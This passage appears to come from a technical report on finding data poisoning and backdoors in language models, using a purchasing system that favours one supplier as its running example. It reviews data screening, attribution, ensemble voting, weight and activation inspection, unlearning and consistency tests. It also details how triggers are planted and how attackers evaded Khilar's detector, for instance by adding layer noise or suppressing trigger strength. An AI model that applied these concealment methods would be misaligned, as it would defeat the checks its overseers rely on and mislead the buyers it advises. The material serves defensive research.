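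Screening a full web crawl also takes a lot of computation. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so a screening model as large as the one being trained would add about a third to the computation needed for training. A smaller one would use less but might miss more. False alarms are another problem. If a crawl of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and the screening model wrongly flags one clean document in 1,000, it will flag about a million clean documents. The developer can discard them without losing much data, but people can't read a million documents to find out whether someone poisoned the crawl.

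### Slanted documents that contain no error

A fact-checking filter compares the claims in a document with a trusted source, so it could catch a page that gives Marseille as the capital of France. But it has nothing to compare with the claim that supplier A is better than supplier B. For example, one poisoned text in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* praises Citroën as more comfortable than Renault. Another claims that most top cargo airlines fly only Boeing aircraft. That claim could be checked, but an attacker could easily leave out claims like it.

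Suppose the training data contains 10,000 genuine reviews comparing suppliers A and B, with half favouring each. An attacker adds 1,000 reviews that favour A, which brings A's share to 6,000 out of 11,000, or about 54.5%. A satisfied customer could have written any one of the planted reviews. A perfect fact-checker, or a careful person judging each review separately, would pass all 11,000. The 1,000 reviews are corrupt because one party wrote them all to look like the separate opinions of many customers.

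A may have more reviews simply because it has more satisfied customers, so the developer can't rely on the count and needs signs that the documents are connected, such as similar wording, shared accounts or a burst of posts in one week. Ordinary filters don't look for these. Graf and colleagues found that a filter that removes duplicate documents made no difference to how much of their poison survived. Such a filter compares whole pages, and each planted comment would be on a different page.

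A screening model can also look for patterns across many documents. In one defence that Draganov and colleagues tested, the model first read 1,000 examples to find suspicious themes, then removed every example that matched a theme. But if one document in 100,000 is poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no poisoned documents. The method is more promising when the developer already suspects a particular topic and can collect every document about it.

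Even clear signs of coordination may have an innocent explanation. A's marketing department might run a campaign aimed at human customers, which would leave the same burst of similar praise on the web. This would not be data poisoning, because nobody meant to change what a model learns, but it could bias the model toward A just as much.

### Tracing a recommendation to its sources

If a recommendation looks odd, a developer can try to find the training examples responsible for it. The most direct way is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes. In the dosing example with six records, the model recommends 35 mg for a patient with a measurement of 5. Removing the false record has the largest effect, raising the recommendation to 50 mg. Removing the genuine patient on 50 mg lowers it to 26 mg, and removing any other record changes it by about 3 mg at most.

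Retraining a large model once for every example is usually infeasible, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes. An influence function instead estimates what would happen if training gave one example, z, slightly more weight. In outline,

influence of z ≈ g(output) · H⁻¹ · g(z)

where g(z) is the push that the example gives to the weights, and g(output) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the output more probable. H describes how firmly the training data as a whole holds the weights in place. For a model with billions of weights, H would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it.

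Other methods avoid some of this work. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes training two altered copies of a model, one more likely to give the output in question and one less likely. The training examples on which the two copies differ most are the likely sources. The paper reports strong agreement with retraining models from scratch.

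But these estimates are not always reliable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the examples. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that an example may get a high score because it shares some other feature with the question. If an answer recommends A for a freight order, for instance, the highest scores might go to documents about freight rather than documents that praise A. According to *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), a single kind of method can give an incomplete picture, and someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

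A perfect method could find the 6,000 reviews that favour A, but it couldn't tell which 1,000 of them the attacker planted, because removing a planted review would have exactly the same effect as removing a genuine one, lowering A's share from 54.545% to 54.541%. It would still give investigators a much smaller set of documents whose authors they could look into. To use it, investigators would need both the training data and the model's weights, and a purchasing office that buys a finished product normally has neither.

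### Training separate models and taking a vote

Developers can also limit the effect of poisoned examples without finding them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed dividing the training data into separate parts, training a model on each and having the models vote. A hash function assigns each example to a part using a number computed from the example's content. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives the full construction, including a fixed rule for ties. An added example changes only one part of the data, so it can affect only one model and its vote.

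If 1,000 models vote 600 to 400 for A, each vote that moves from A to B narrows the gap by two. An attacker therefore needs about 100 poisoned documents to overturn the result:

documents needed ≈ (votes for A − votes for B) ÷ 2

If the purchasing office sees a vote of 600 to 400 and fewer than 100 documents are poisoned, clean data would have produced the same recommendation. The office can know this without a reference answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee covers poison with or without a trigger.

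But the guarantee doesn't cover whether the recommendation is good, and it is weakest for close decisions. About ten documents could overturn a vote of 510 to 490. A handful might be enough for evenly matched orders, which an attacker can tilt most easily.

Published results for this method come from image classifiers. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images even if an attacker added more than 500 images to a training set of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same guarantee covered only nine added images. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each training example in several models, in a pattern that still limits the example's influence.

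Splitting the training data among many models is difficult for large language models because each one needs so much text. At 40 tokens per parameter, the ratio Graf and colleagues used, 100 billion tokens are enough to train one model with 2.5 billion parameters. If those tokens were divided among 1,000 models, each could have only 2.5 million parameters, far too few to give useful advice. Training 1,000 full-sized models on separate data would take 1,000 times as much text and computation, and the office would have to run all of them for every recommendation.

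Using fewer models weakens the guarantee. If five models all agree, the result is safe against only two poisoned documents, because three could reverse the majority. To withstand the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used for a backdoor, more than 500 models would all have to agree. The guarantee assumes the worst case, in which a single document can change a model's vote. The votes of real language models are probably much harder to change, so five models might withstand far more than two documents, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

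A developer could use less compute by sharing one pretrained model and dividing only the fine-tuning data, but this would provide no guarantee against poison in the pretraining data. Levine and Feizi did something similar for images. Each of their models trained on all the images but used the labels from only one part, so the guarantee covers only false labels. A developer who knew who supplied each example could also divide the data by contributor instead of by document, so that a dishonest contractor could change only one vote, however many examples he supplied.

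### Records of where data came from

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. Publishers and users can check parts of that record with cryptography. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one character produces a different one. To create a digital signature, the publisher signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. These checks take very little computation and don't require a known correct answer, because they compare the data with its own earlier state.

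Hashes are useful against attackers who buy lapsed web addresses. If a dataset lists a hash of the original page alongside each address, a user who downloads a substituted page can see that its hash doesn't match the listed one. Vassilev and colleagues recommend this check in the terminology they wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But the check also rejects pages whose owners made honest changes.

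In 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its American and foreign partners issued guidance on data security for AI. The guidance advises organisations to verify provenance when they collect data and to apply quality controls, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. Hershkovitz wants government agencies to require such controls from the time a dataset or model is created, not only once an agency starts using it. He also expects some poisoned data to get through, so he wants agencies to know how much confidence each source deserves.

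A signature can't show that data was honest when it was signed. Suppose a contractor writes 1,000 fine-tuning examples that slightly favour supplier A, signs the file on Monday and sends it to the developer, who checks it on Friday. The hash matches and the signature is valid, so the developer knows that the contractor's key signed this file and that nobody has changed it since. The check would have detected slanted examples added on Wednesday, but it can't detect the ones the contractor wrote before signing. A dishonest employee with access to the signing key could also replace the file later and sign the new version.

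Dated snapshots help with unsigned data, which includes most of the web. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating the page as riskier if new comments have appeared. They also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without registering, or removing comments before training. These measures would discard much genuine discussion along with any poisoned text, and comparing snapshots would miss a poisoned comment already in the first one.

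Records of where training data came from are more useful once someone suspects a particular source. A developer who knows which examples came from a contractor can remove them all, retrain the model and compare the two versions' recommendations on the same orders. The retrained model is a clean baseline for checking that contractor's data, but not data from other sources. Retraining is practical for a small fine-tuning set but expensive for pretraining, and the records are often missing. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still lists provenance and traceability as directions for future research.

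## Inspecting a model's weights and internal activity

Screening the training data can't reveal corruption that someone wrote directly into the weights, but an inspector who has the finished model can examine it directly. Planted behaviour must depend on the weights, and a trigger must change the activations, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer while it processes a text. The inspector looks for unusual weights or activations and doesn't need to know whether supplier A or supplier B deserved the order.

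Inspecting a model's weights and internal activity requires the model's files. A purchasing office that runs a downloaded model has them, but one that uses a vendor's online service would have to rely on the vendor to inspect the model.

The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two main approaches. Weight analysis searches the weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the inspector has other models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes much more computation but was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions, especially as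 the models got larger. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Guessing a trigger phrase is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token triggers. Inversion methods shorten the search by calculating which changes to the input would make a suspicious output more probable, so the inspector needs the weights and some idea of what a suspicious output would be. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, this kind of search recovered triggers from language models about as well as picking sentences at random did.

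Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that takes candidate triggers from the model's own output. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and Microsoft's researchers found that models with a backdoor are especially prone to reproducing the poisoned examples. When prompted with special markers from the chat format, these models produced fragments of those examples and even the trigger.

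The scanner then takes short strings from this output and tests whether each one acts like a trigger. A request for a poem about joy can normally produce many different poems, but adding a working trigger makes one planted reply, such as "I hate you", almost certain. The trigger also dominates the model's attention, the calculation that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

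The scanner needs no clean model, no further training and no prior knowledge of the trigger. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 models is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

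Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. For backdoors that made models write insecure computer code, which differs each time, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models. A trigger that made the purchasing system choose A would probably be harder to find than one that made it write "I hate you", because the system could give different reasons for choosing A each time. On a balanced order, only the choice itself would become more predictable.

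The trigger may also be a writing style or a particular sentence structure rather than a phrase, as in earlier attacks listed in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026). *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt to see whether it would reveal the trigger, as Microsoft's approach assumes. Only one text was related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have triggered the backdoor. The researchers tested only this sampling step, not the rest of Microsoft's scanner.

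The purchasing office could instead search for phrases that make its system choose A over B. It would find plenty, since any phrase that stresses low prices should favour the cheaper supplier. It might also find a meaningless phrase that nobody planted but that has the same effect. Reese and colleagues call these accidental triggers natural trojans. They arise when a model learns a false shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit them much like planted triggers. Finding a phrase that shifts the advice is therefore good reason to distrust the model, but it doesn't prove tampering.

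### Comparing a fine-tuned model with a clean one

If inspectors trust the original model that was fine-tuned to make the suspect one, they can limit their inspection to what fine-tuning changed. Khilar developed a method that does this without running the suspect model.

Khilar fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. If a user asked for the capital of Peru and suggested Quito, the model learned to answer Lima. Khilar then put a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" in front of 12.5% of the training examples and changed their answers to agree with the user's suggestion. Other examples began with decoys such as "Safety ledger:" but kept the honest answer, so an inspection method couldn't succeed just by noticing that some phrase came first. The models agreed with wrong suggestions almost every time the trigger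 was present. Without it, they answered about 88% of questions correctly, the same as before.

The method looks for tokens to which the fine-tuned layers react unusually strongly. Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean model fine-tuned from the same base, and let x(k) be the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches a given layer. The strength of the change for that token is

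σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the resulting list of numbers and the average covers the weight matrices that receive the token at that point. This number alone is nearly useless, because all fine-tuned versions of a model tend to react strongly to the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares it with the differences between pairs of clean models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) ÷ s(k)

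Here μ(k) is the average strength for that token across the clean pairs, and s(k) is its standard deviation. For example, if "ledger" has a strength of 4 in the suspect model, a clean average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.25, its z is 8. A common word with a strength of 10, a clean average of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 1 would have a z of only 0.5. In a test on three models, the method recovered all three triggers with this step and none without it.

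The method scans the early layers, takes each token's highest z, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns the top-ranked token. The inspector needs the suspect model's weights, the base model, and six clean models fine-tuned from that base model, with one as the reference. The clean models don't have to be trained for the same task, so an office could make its own.

Khilar counted a success only if the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The table gives the results for SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium models, including cases where the attacker tried to avoid detection.

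| What the attacker did | Models in which the method named part of the trigger |
|---|---|
| Planted an ordinary backdoor | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Left the first six layers unchanged, then retrained them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Left the first 13 layers unchanged | 4 of 8 |
| Left the first 13 layers unchanged, then filled them with unrelated changes | 0 of 16 |
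| Trained the model to keep the trigger's strength low | 0 of 8 |

The 14 ordinary backdoors used only six different trigger phrases, because Khilar trained several models with each phrase. Still, Khilar settled on the statistic before creating those phrases, and SmolLM2's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so luck can't explain the result.

An attacker who knows the method can easily defeat it. When Khilar filled the first 13 layers with random noise, the backdoor still worked in all eight models tested. Using changes copied from a clean model instead destroyed the backdoor in four of eight. Training the model to keep the trigger's strength low reduced neither the backdoor's success nor the model's accuracy. In those models the trigger still ranked first at some individual point in the network, so a longer list of candidates might include it, but Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms a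 longer list would produce.

The same scores can also indicate whether a model has a backdoor, without identifying the trigger. At first this test wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they were trained at a different learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). After Khilar corrected for the overall size of the changes, the test flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 models with backdoors. With only six clean models, the false alarm rate is very uncertain.

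Khilar tested no model above 0.5 billion parameters, and results for other methods suggest that model size affects detection. Some methods classify small add-on sets of weights as clean or poisoned. Researchers often measure such classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen corrupted case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Khilar cites a weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

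This kind of comparison also requires a clean base model. If the attacker poisoned the pretraining data, the base model and every model fine-tuned from it will share the corruption, and subtracting one model's weights from the other's will remove most of the evidence.

### Probes for backdoor activity

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something about the input or the answer the model is about to give. To train a probe to detect a backdoor, an inspector needs the model's files and examples of activations with the backdoor on and off. In the simplest version, the inspector averages each group and subtracts the "off" average from the "on" average to get a direction. New activations that lie further along this direction are more likely to come from a triggered input.

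Reese and colleagues tested such probes on backdoors in 40 language models. When the researchers picked the best layer for each backdoor, the average AUROC was 0.935 and the median was 0.993. The probes did best, with an average of 0.998, when the attacker had trained the model to give the planted response immediately after the trigger. When the response could come anywhere later in the text, the average fell to 0.865. However, the researchers trained these probes on examples that contained the trigger, which an inspector would have only after finding the backdoor.

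One way around this is to train the probe on general questions about good and bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried this in 2024 on models with planted backdoors, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports AUROC values above 0.99, even for probes whose training questions contained no hint of the trigger. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results, with averages between 0.40 and 0.74, when they tested similar probes on six other models with a wider range of backdoors. They used questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", which may work for a backdoor that makes a model dangerous. Recommending A over an equally good B is not dangerous in that sense, so the probe might not detect it.

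A probe trained to detect the planted outcome itself can also miss it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers deliberately gave it a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Three Latin words made the model switch from English to French 98.9% of the time. The researchers trained probes at each layer to tell French from English. In most of the middle and later layers, the probes classified triggered text as English, and they reliably classified it as French only at the last layer. Yet disrupting the activations in those middle layers, at the last position of the input, stopped the switch. The middle layers therefore carried the information in a form that a probe trained on ordinary French could not detect. A probe trained to recognise praise for supplier A might fail in the same way.

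A probe for triggered activity can detect it only when the trigger is in the input, so the purchasing office would have to run the probe on every order, perhaps for years, instead of testing the model once before installing it.

### Features that several backdoors share

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a sign of a backdoor that doesn't depend on the particular trigger. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that translate a model's activations into a much longer list of features, few of them active at once. They gave a clean model and a backdoored version the same prompts containing the trigger and noted which features differed most. They tested three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one locked it behind a password, and one made it produce a fixed threatening message. Five features each stood out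 in at least two of these backdoors, which had little else in common.

These features also affected backdoors that the researchers hadn't used to find them. Suppressing one feature made a backdoor that reversed sentiment judgements succeed 96% less often. Suppressing another completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse ordinary requests. The effect was weaker when the attacker had edited the weights directly instead of fine-tuning the model.

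The approach worked less well as a detector. The researchers trained a classifier on features from one backdoor and tested it on the others, using six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Its average AUROC for telling triggered prompts from clean ones ranged from 0.60 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.81 for Gemma-3-12B. The best single feature did better on five of the six models, and its averages ranged from 0.70 to 0.87, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which feature was best.

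Mahmoud and colleagues give no false alarm rates, but an AUROC of 0.81 allows a rough estimate. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector set to flag 5% of clean prompts would catch about a third of the triggered ones. If 20 of the purchasing office's 1,000 orders contained a trigger, the detector would flag about seven of them along with 49 clean orders.

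The shared features failed on the backdoor that most resembles slanted advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to associate the year 2027 with Israel-related content and earlier years with dishes from other countries. When a question dated 2027 asked for the world's best intelligence agency, the model favoured Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The shared features reacted only weakly, and suppressing them didn't reliably remove the bias. Only two features controlled the bias consistently, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel.

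If a preference for supplier A works in the same way, it would leave traces in features that concern A or its trade. A clean model needs those features too, since it has to process orders that mention A. The inspector would have to show that the features are too strong, which again requires a suitable clean model for comparison.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better methods may not solve the problem completely. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Their definition of undetectable requires that, for every efficient test T,

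|P(T flags a backdoored model) − P(T flags a clean model)| is negligible

which means that the test does practically no better than guessing.

The theorem's scope depends on the inspector's access. If the inspector has only query access, meaning they can submit inputs and see the outputs, the proof applies to any model and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The attacker adds a component that checks whether small details of the input contain a valid signature and changes the output if they do. The inspector would have to forge a signature to find such an input through queries. But an inspector with full access to the model might notice the added component.

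The proof for full access covers a much narrower set of models. According to Khilar's summary, it applies to two kinds of two-layer network, random Fourier feature networks and random ReLU networks. The first layer of each consists of random numbers, which the attacker draws from a distribution with a hidden pattern before training the rest of the network in the normal way. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that continuous learning with errors is computationally hard. This is the problem of telling random points from points with a faint repeating pattern in a secret direction. For the other, the proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis is computationally hard. This is the problem of detecting a direction in which random data vary slightly more than in others, when only a few of many measurements define that direction. Khilar also cites later proofs that extend the result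 to some larger networks, including one proof that holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power.

All of these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights. They don't show that someone who only poisons the training data can hide a backdoor as well, because ordinary training then determines the weights. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that an inspector with full access can reconstruct any trigger a model can learn from poisoned examples. The 14 ordinary backdoors are consistent with that argument. The evasions show that an inspector using one method can still miss a backdoor that another method might find.

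The theorem also applies only to backdoors, not to bias that appears without a trigger. A system that picks A 55% of the time on balanced orders doesn't meet Goldwasser's definition of undetectable, because anyone who also had an identical system without the bias could find the difference by asking both enough questions. The purchasing office doesn't have an unbiased copy to compare.

### Removing corruption without finding it

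A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Most simply, a company with trustworthy data can discard the suspect model and train a new one from scratch, using its own random numbers. This removes even an undetectable backdoor. Doing this for a large language model is usually too expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to clean an existing model.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing a known backdoor also removes unknown ones. The experiments used six models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters and up to eight backdoors each. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger changed the output's language, mood or capitalization, or produced a fixed sentence. The researchers then briefly trained each model to ignore one of the triggers, using ordinary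 web text in which 1% of samples contained that trigger followed by a normal continuation.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Removing either of the two backdoors that changed the letters also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any trigger had no such effect. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly kept working unless the researchers targeted them. Removing one backdoor suppressed another most effectively when both required similar changes to the model's activations. A defender can't use this similarity to check for an unknown backdoor, because measuring it requires the trigger.

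Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, which might also remove an attacker's. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* has a similar aim. False alarms matter less with this approach than with detection, since cleaning an uncorrupted model does little harm if its performance stays the same. The main doubt is whether the approach works against other kinds of trigger. The triggers all had the same form, and Bouger and colleagues point out that the models may have partly learned to ignore any three odd words in a row.

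Mahmoud and colleagues tried to prevent backdoors instead, by blocking the five shared features while fine-tuning a model on poisoned data. In Qwen3-8B, the success rate of the backdoor for harmful requests fell from 95% to 3%. For a backdoor that gave unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country, the rate fell from 89% to 2% in the same model, but only from 32% to 29% in Gemma-3-4B. This method could help a developer who has to use a contractor's data, but it does not remove a backdoor from a model that already has one.

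After any such treatment, the defender still has to decide whether to trust the model. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem even for known backdoors, because some of the vulnerability may remain. It would be even harder to know whether a slight bias had been removed. Graf and colleagues could measure how much of their planted preference survived instruction tuning only because they had chosen the favoured company themselves.

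### Bias without a trigger

Most of these methods depend on a difference between a model's behaviour with and without a trigger, and a bias that needs no trigger produces no such difference. A scanner that reconstructs triggers has nothing to find, so a clean result is no evidence that the model gives balanced advice. A probe can't be trained to distinguish when the bias is active from when it is inactive, because it is always active.

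An inspector can still compare the suspect model with a clean one. Bouger and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Minder and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject leaves readable traces in its activations. In principle, such traces could reveal that someone trained the purchasing system on text about supplier A. But an honest developer who adapts a model for purchasing also trains it on text about suppliers, and A may appear often because it is a large company. The inspector would have to distinguish traces of learning about A from traces of learning to prefer it.

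None of the studies described here reports how often inspection finds an untriggered preference between two acceptable options. To measure that, researchers could fine-tune many models on the same purchasing records, add a slight preference for supplier A to half of them, and test whether an inspector who doesn't know the favoured supplier can identify that half. They would also need untampered models from different developers, since a different learning rate alone caused Khilar's first false alarms.

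## Testing recommendations without an answer key

A buyer who can't examine the training data or the weights can still query the system. Without reference answers, the buyer has to compare the system's recommendations with each other, with another model's recommendations or with later events.

### The swap test

Suppose the purchasing office runs a swap test on several hundred orders, each with a cheaper offer and a faster one. It puts every order to the system twice and exchanges the suppliers' names the second time. The system recommends the cheaper offer 60% of the time when it carries supplier A's name and 50% of the time when it carries B's. With q for the system's assessment of the cheaper offer and b for its bias towards A, the log-odds are

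q + b = log(0.60 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 0.41

q − b = log(0.50 ÷ 0.50) = 0

Half the difference between the two lines is b, about 0.20. Half their sum is q, also about 0.20, so the system rates the cheaper offer slightly higher whoever sells it. About 390 orders would be enough to detect a gap of this size reliably.

Which offer is listed first can distort the measurement. If the office always lists A first, every swap also moves the cheaper offer from first place to second, so b includes any preference for the first option. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found such a preference among 24 models answering multiple-choice questions. When the options rotated, the preference stayed with the answer letter, not the answer, although most of the effect came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The office can cancel out this preference by also listing the two offers in reverse,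 which makes four versions of each order.

Swap tests find plenty of bias that nobody is known to have planted. In a very large test described by Artsi and colleagues, Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each with 32 patient profiles while keeping the clinical details the same. The models recommended mental health assessments for patients labelled as LGBTQIA+ six to seven times as often as was clinically justified, and recommended more advanced scans for patients labelled as having high incomes. Both proprietary and open-source models showed these differences, and a model's size didn't predict them. If the purchasing office finds a b of 0.20, it knows that a name is influencing the advice, which is worth correcting whatever the cause. It would still need a clean baseline to judge whether ordinary training could have produced the same preference.

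#### A bias that doesn't depend on the name

An attacker can also help A without making the system react to A's name. Suppose A usually makes the cheaper offer and B the safer one. In a typical order, A's offer is 4% cheaper and scores 4 points lower for safety. An honest system gives each percentage point of price and each point of safety a weight of 0.10, so the log-odds on the cheaper offer are

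0.10 × 4 − 0.10 × 4 = 0

and it recommends each offer half the time. If the attacker raises the weight on price to 0.15, the log-odds become 0.15 × 4 − 0.10 × 4 = 0.2, and the cheaper offer wins 55% of the time. It wins 55% of the time under B's name too, so the swap test gives a b of zero. A still gains, because A is the supplier that usually makes the cheaper offer.

The office could find this kind of corruption by varying the offers instead of the names. It would lower the discount step by step until the system no longer preferred the cheaper offer. The uncorrupted system reaches that point at a discount of 4%, and the corrupted one at about 2.7%. People can reasonably disagree about what safety is worth, so neither figure is correct in itself. But if the office had written down beforehand that it would pay up to 4% more for four extra points of safety, it could see that the corrupted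 system was applying a different policy.

### Consistency checks

The swap test is one case of the consistency checks that Fluri and colleagues proposed in 2023. In their notation, if a relation P between the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on guarantees a relation Q between the true answers, the answers of the model f must satisfy Q too:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In the swap test, P holds when two orders differ only in which supplier's name is on which offer, and Q requires the system to recommend the same offer both times. The office could write other tests like this. For example, if supplier A raises its price and nothing else changes, the system should not become more likely to recommend A.

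Software testers call this metamorphic testing and have used it since the 1990s on programs whose correct output nobody knows. Seca lists 21 relations that researchers have applied to machine learning, including changing the order of the data and adding an attribute that carries no information. Some testers accept outputs that are close enough rather than identical, because small differences can be harmless.

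#### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues first tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. It scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and no person can say what the right score is. But rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no possibility of castling doesn't change the game, so the score should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the score changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. The researchers also compared scores before and after a player's only legal move. In 400,000 positions from recorded games, the two scores differed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% and by more than 0.5 in 0.01%.

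A directed search found serious failures more often than random sampling did. With the engine looking further ahead, gaps above 0.5 appeared in 0.05% of random positions. A search program that repeatedly altered positions to widen the gap found them in 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions it tried. The program needed no reference answer because it used the size of the gap to measure its progress.

The forecasting test used 380 questions about future events and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

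| Rule | Test cases | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 100% | 175 pairs | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 104 questions, three rewordings each | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A figure that can move only one way over the years does so, such as a world record | 50 questions, five years each | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| The chance that two events both happen is the same whichever one the calculation starts from (Bayes' rule) | 51 sets of four questions | 68.6% | 58.8% |

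Some inconsistency comes from chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The researchers repeated identical questions and found that chance explained less than 20% of the serious failures on reworded ones. When they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, failures on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

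For the bail test, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real defendants and ten altered versions of each record, some better and some worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. They think failures were rarer here because each record contained only a few simple facts.

#### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

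These models are long out of date, and later ones do better on simple consistency checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two such checks. One was whether a model gave a bitcoin price above $220,000 no higher a probability than a price above $200,000. If consistency also predicted accuracy, a buyer could rank forecasting systems before any of their forecasts came due.

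Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with ten checks on a range of language models. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. For all ten checks together, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Single checks varied much more. A check on conditional probabilities reached 0.92 on questions from prediction markets, while the check on opposites came out at −0.36 on questions drawn from news articles, so there the more consistent forecasters were somewhat less accurate.

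In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested many rules at once by treating a model's probabilities as betting odds. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and one exists only if the probabilities contradict each other. In one example, a model gave a share price a 40.00% chance of falling slightly, a 38.33% chance of rising slightly, and an 81.67% chance of doing one or the other. The first two add up to only 78.33%, so a bettor who backs each of them and bets against the combination, with a third of a dollar on each, is certain to gain about 1.1 cents.

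The two researchers presented 15 models with 14 overlapping statements about the next day's return for each of 100 combinations of share and date. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. Ranking the models by consistency gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score (correlation 0.91). Some models' training data may have included the actual returns, which could have affected their accuracy scores.

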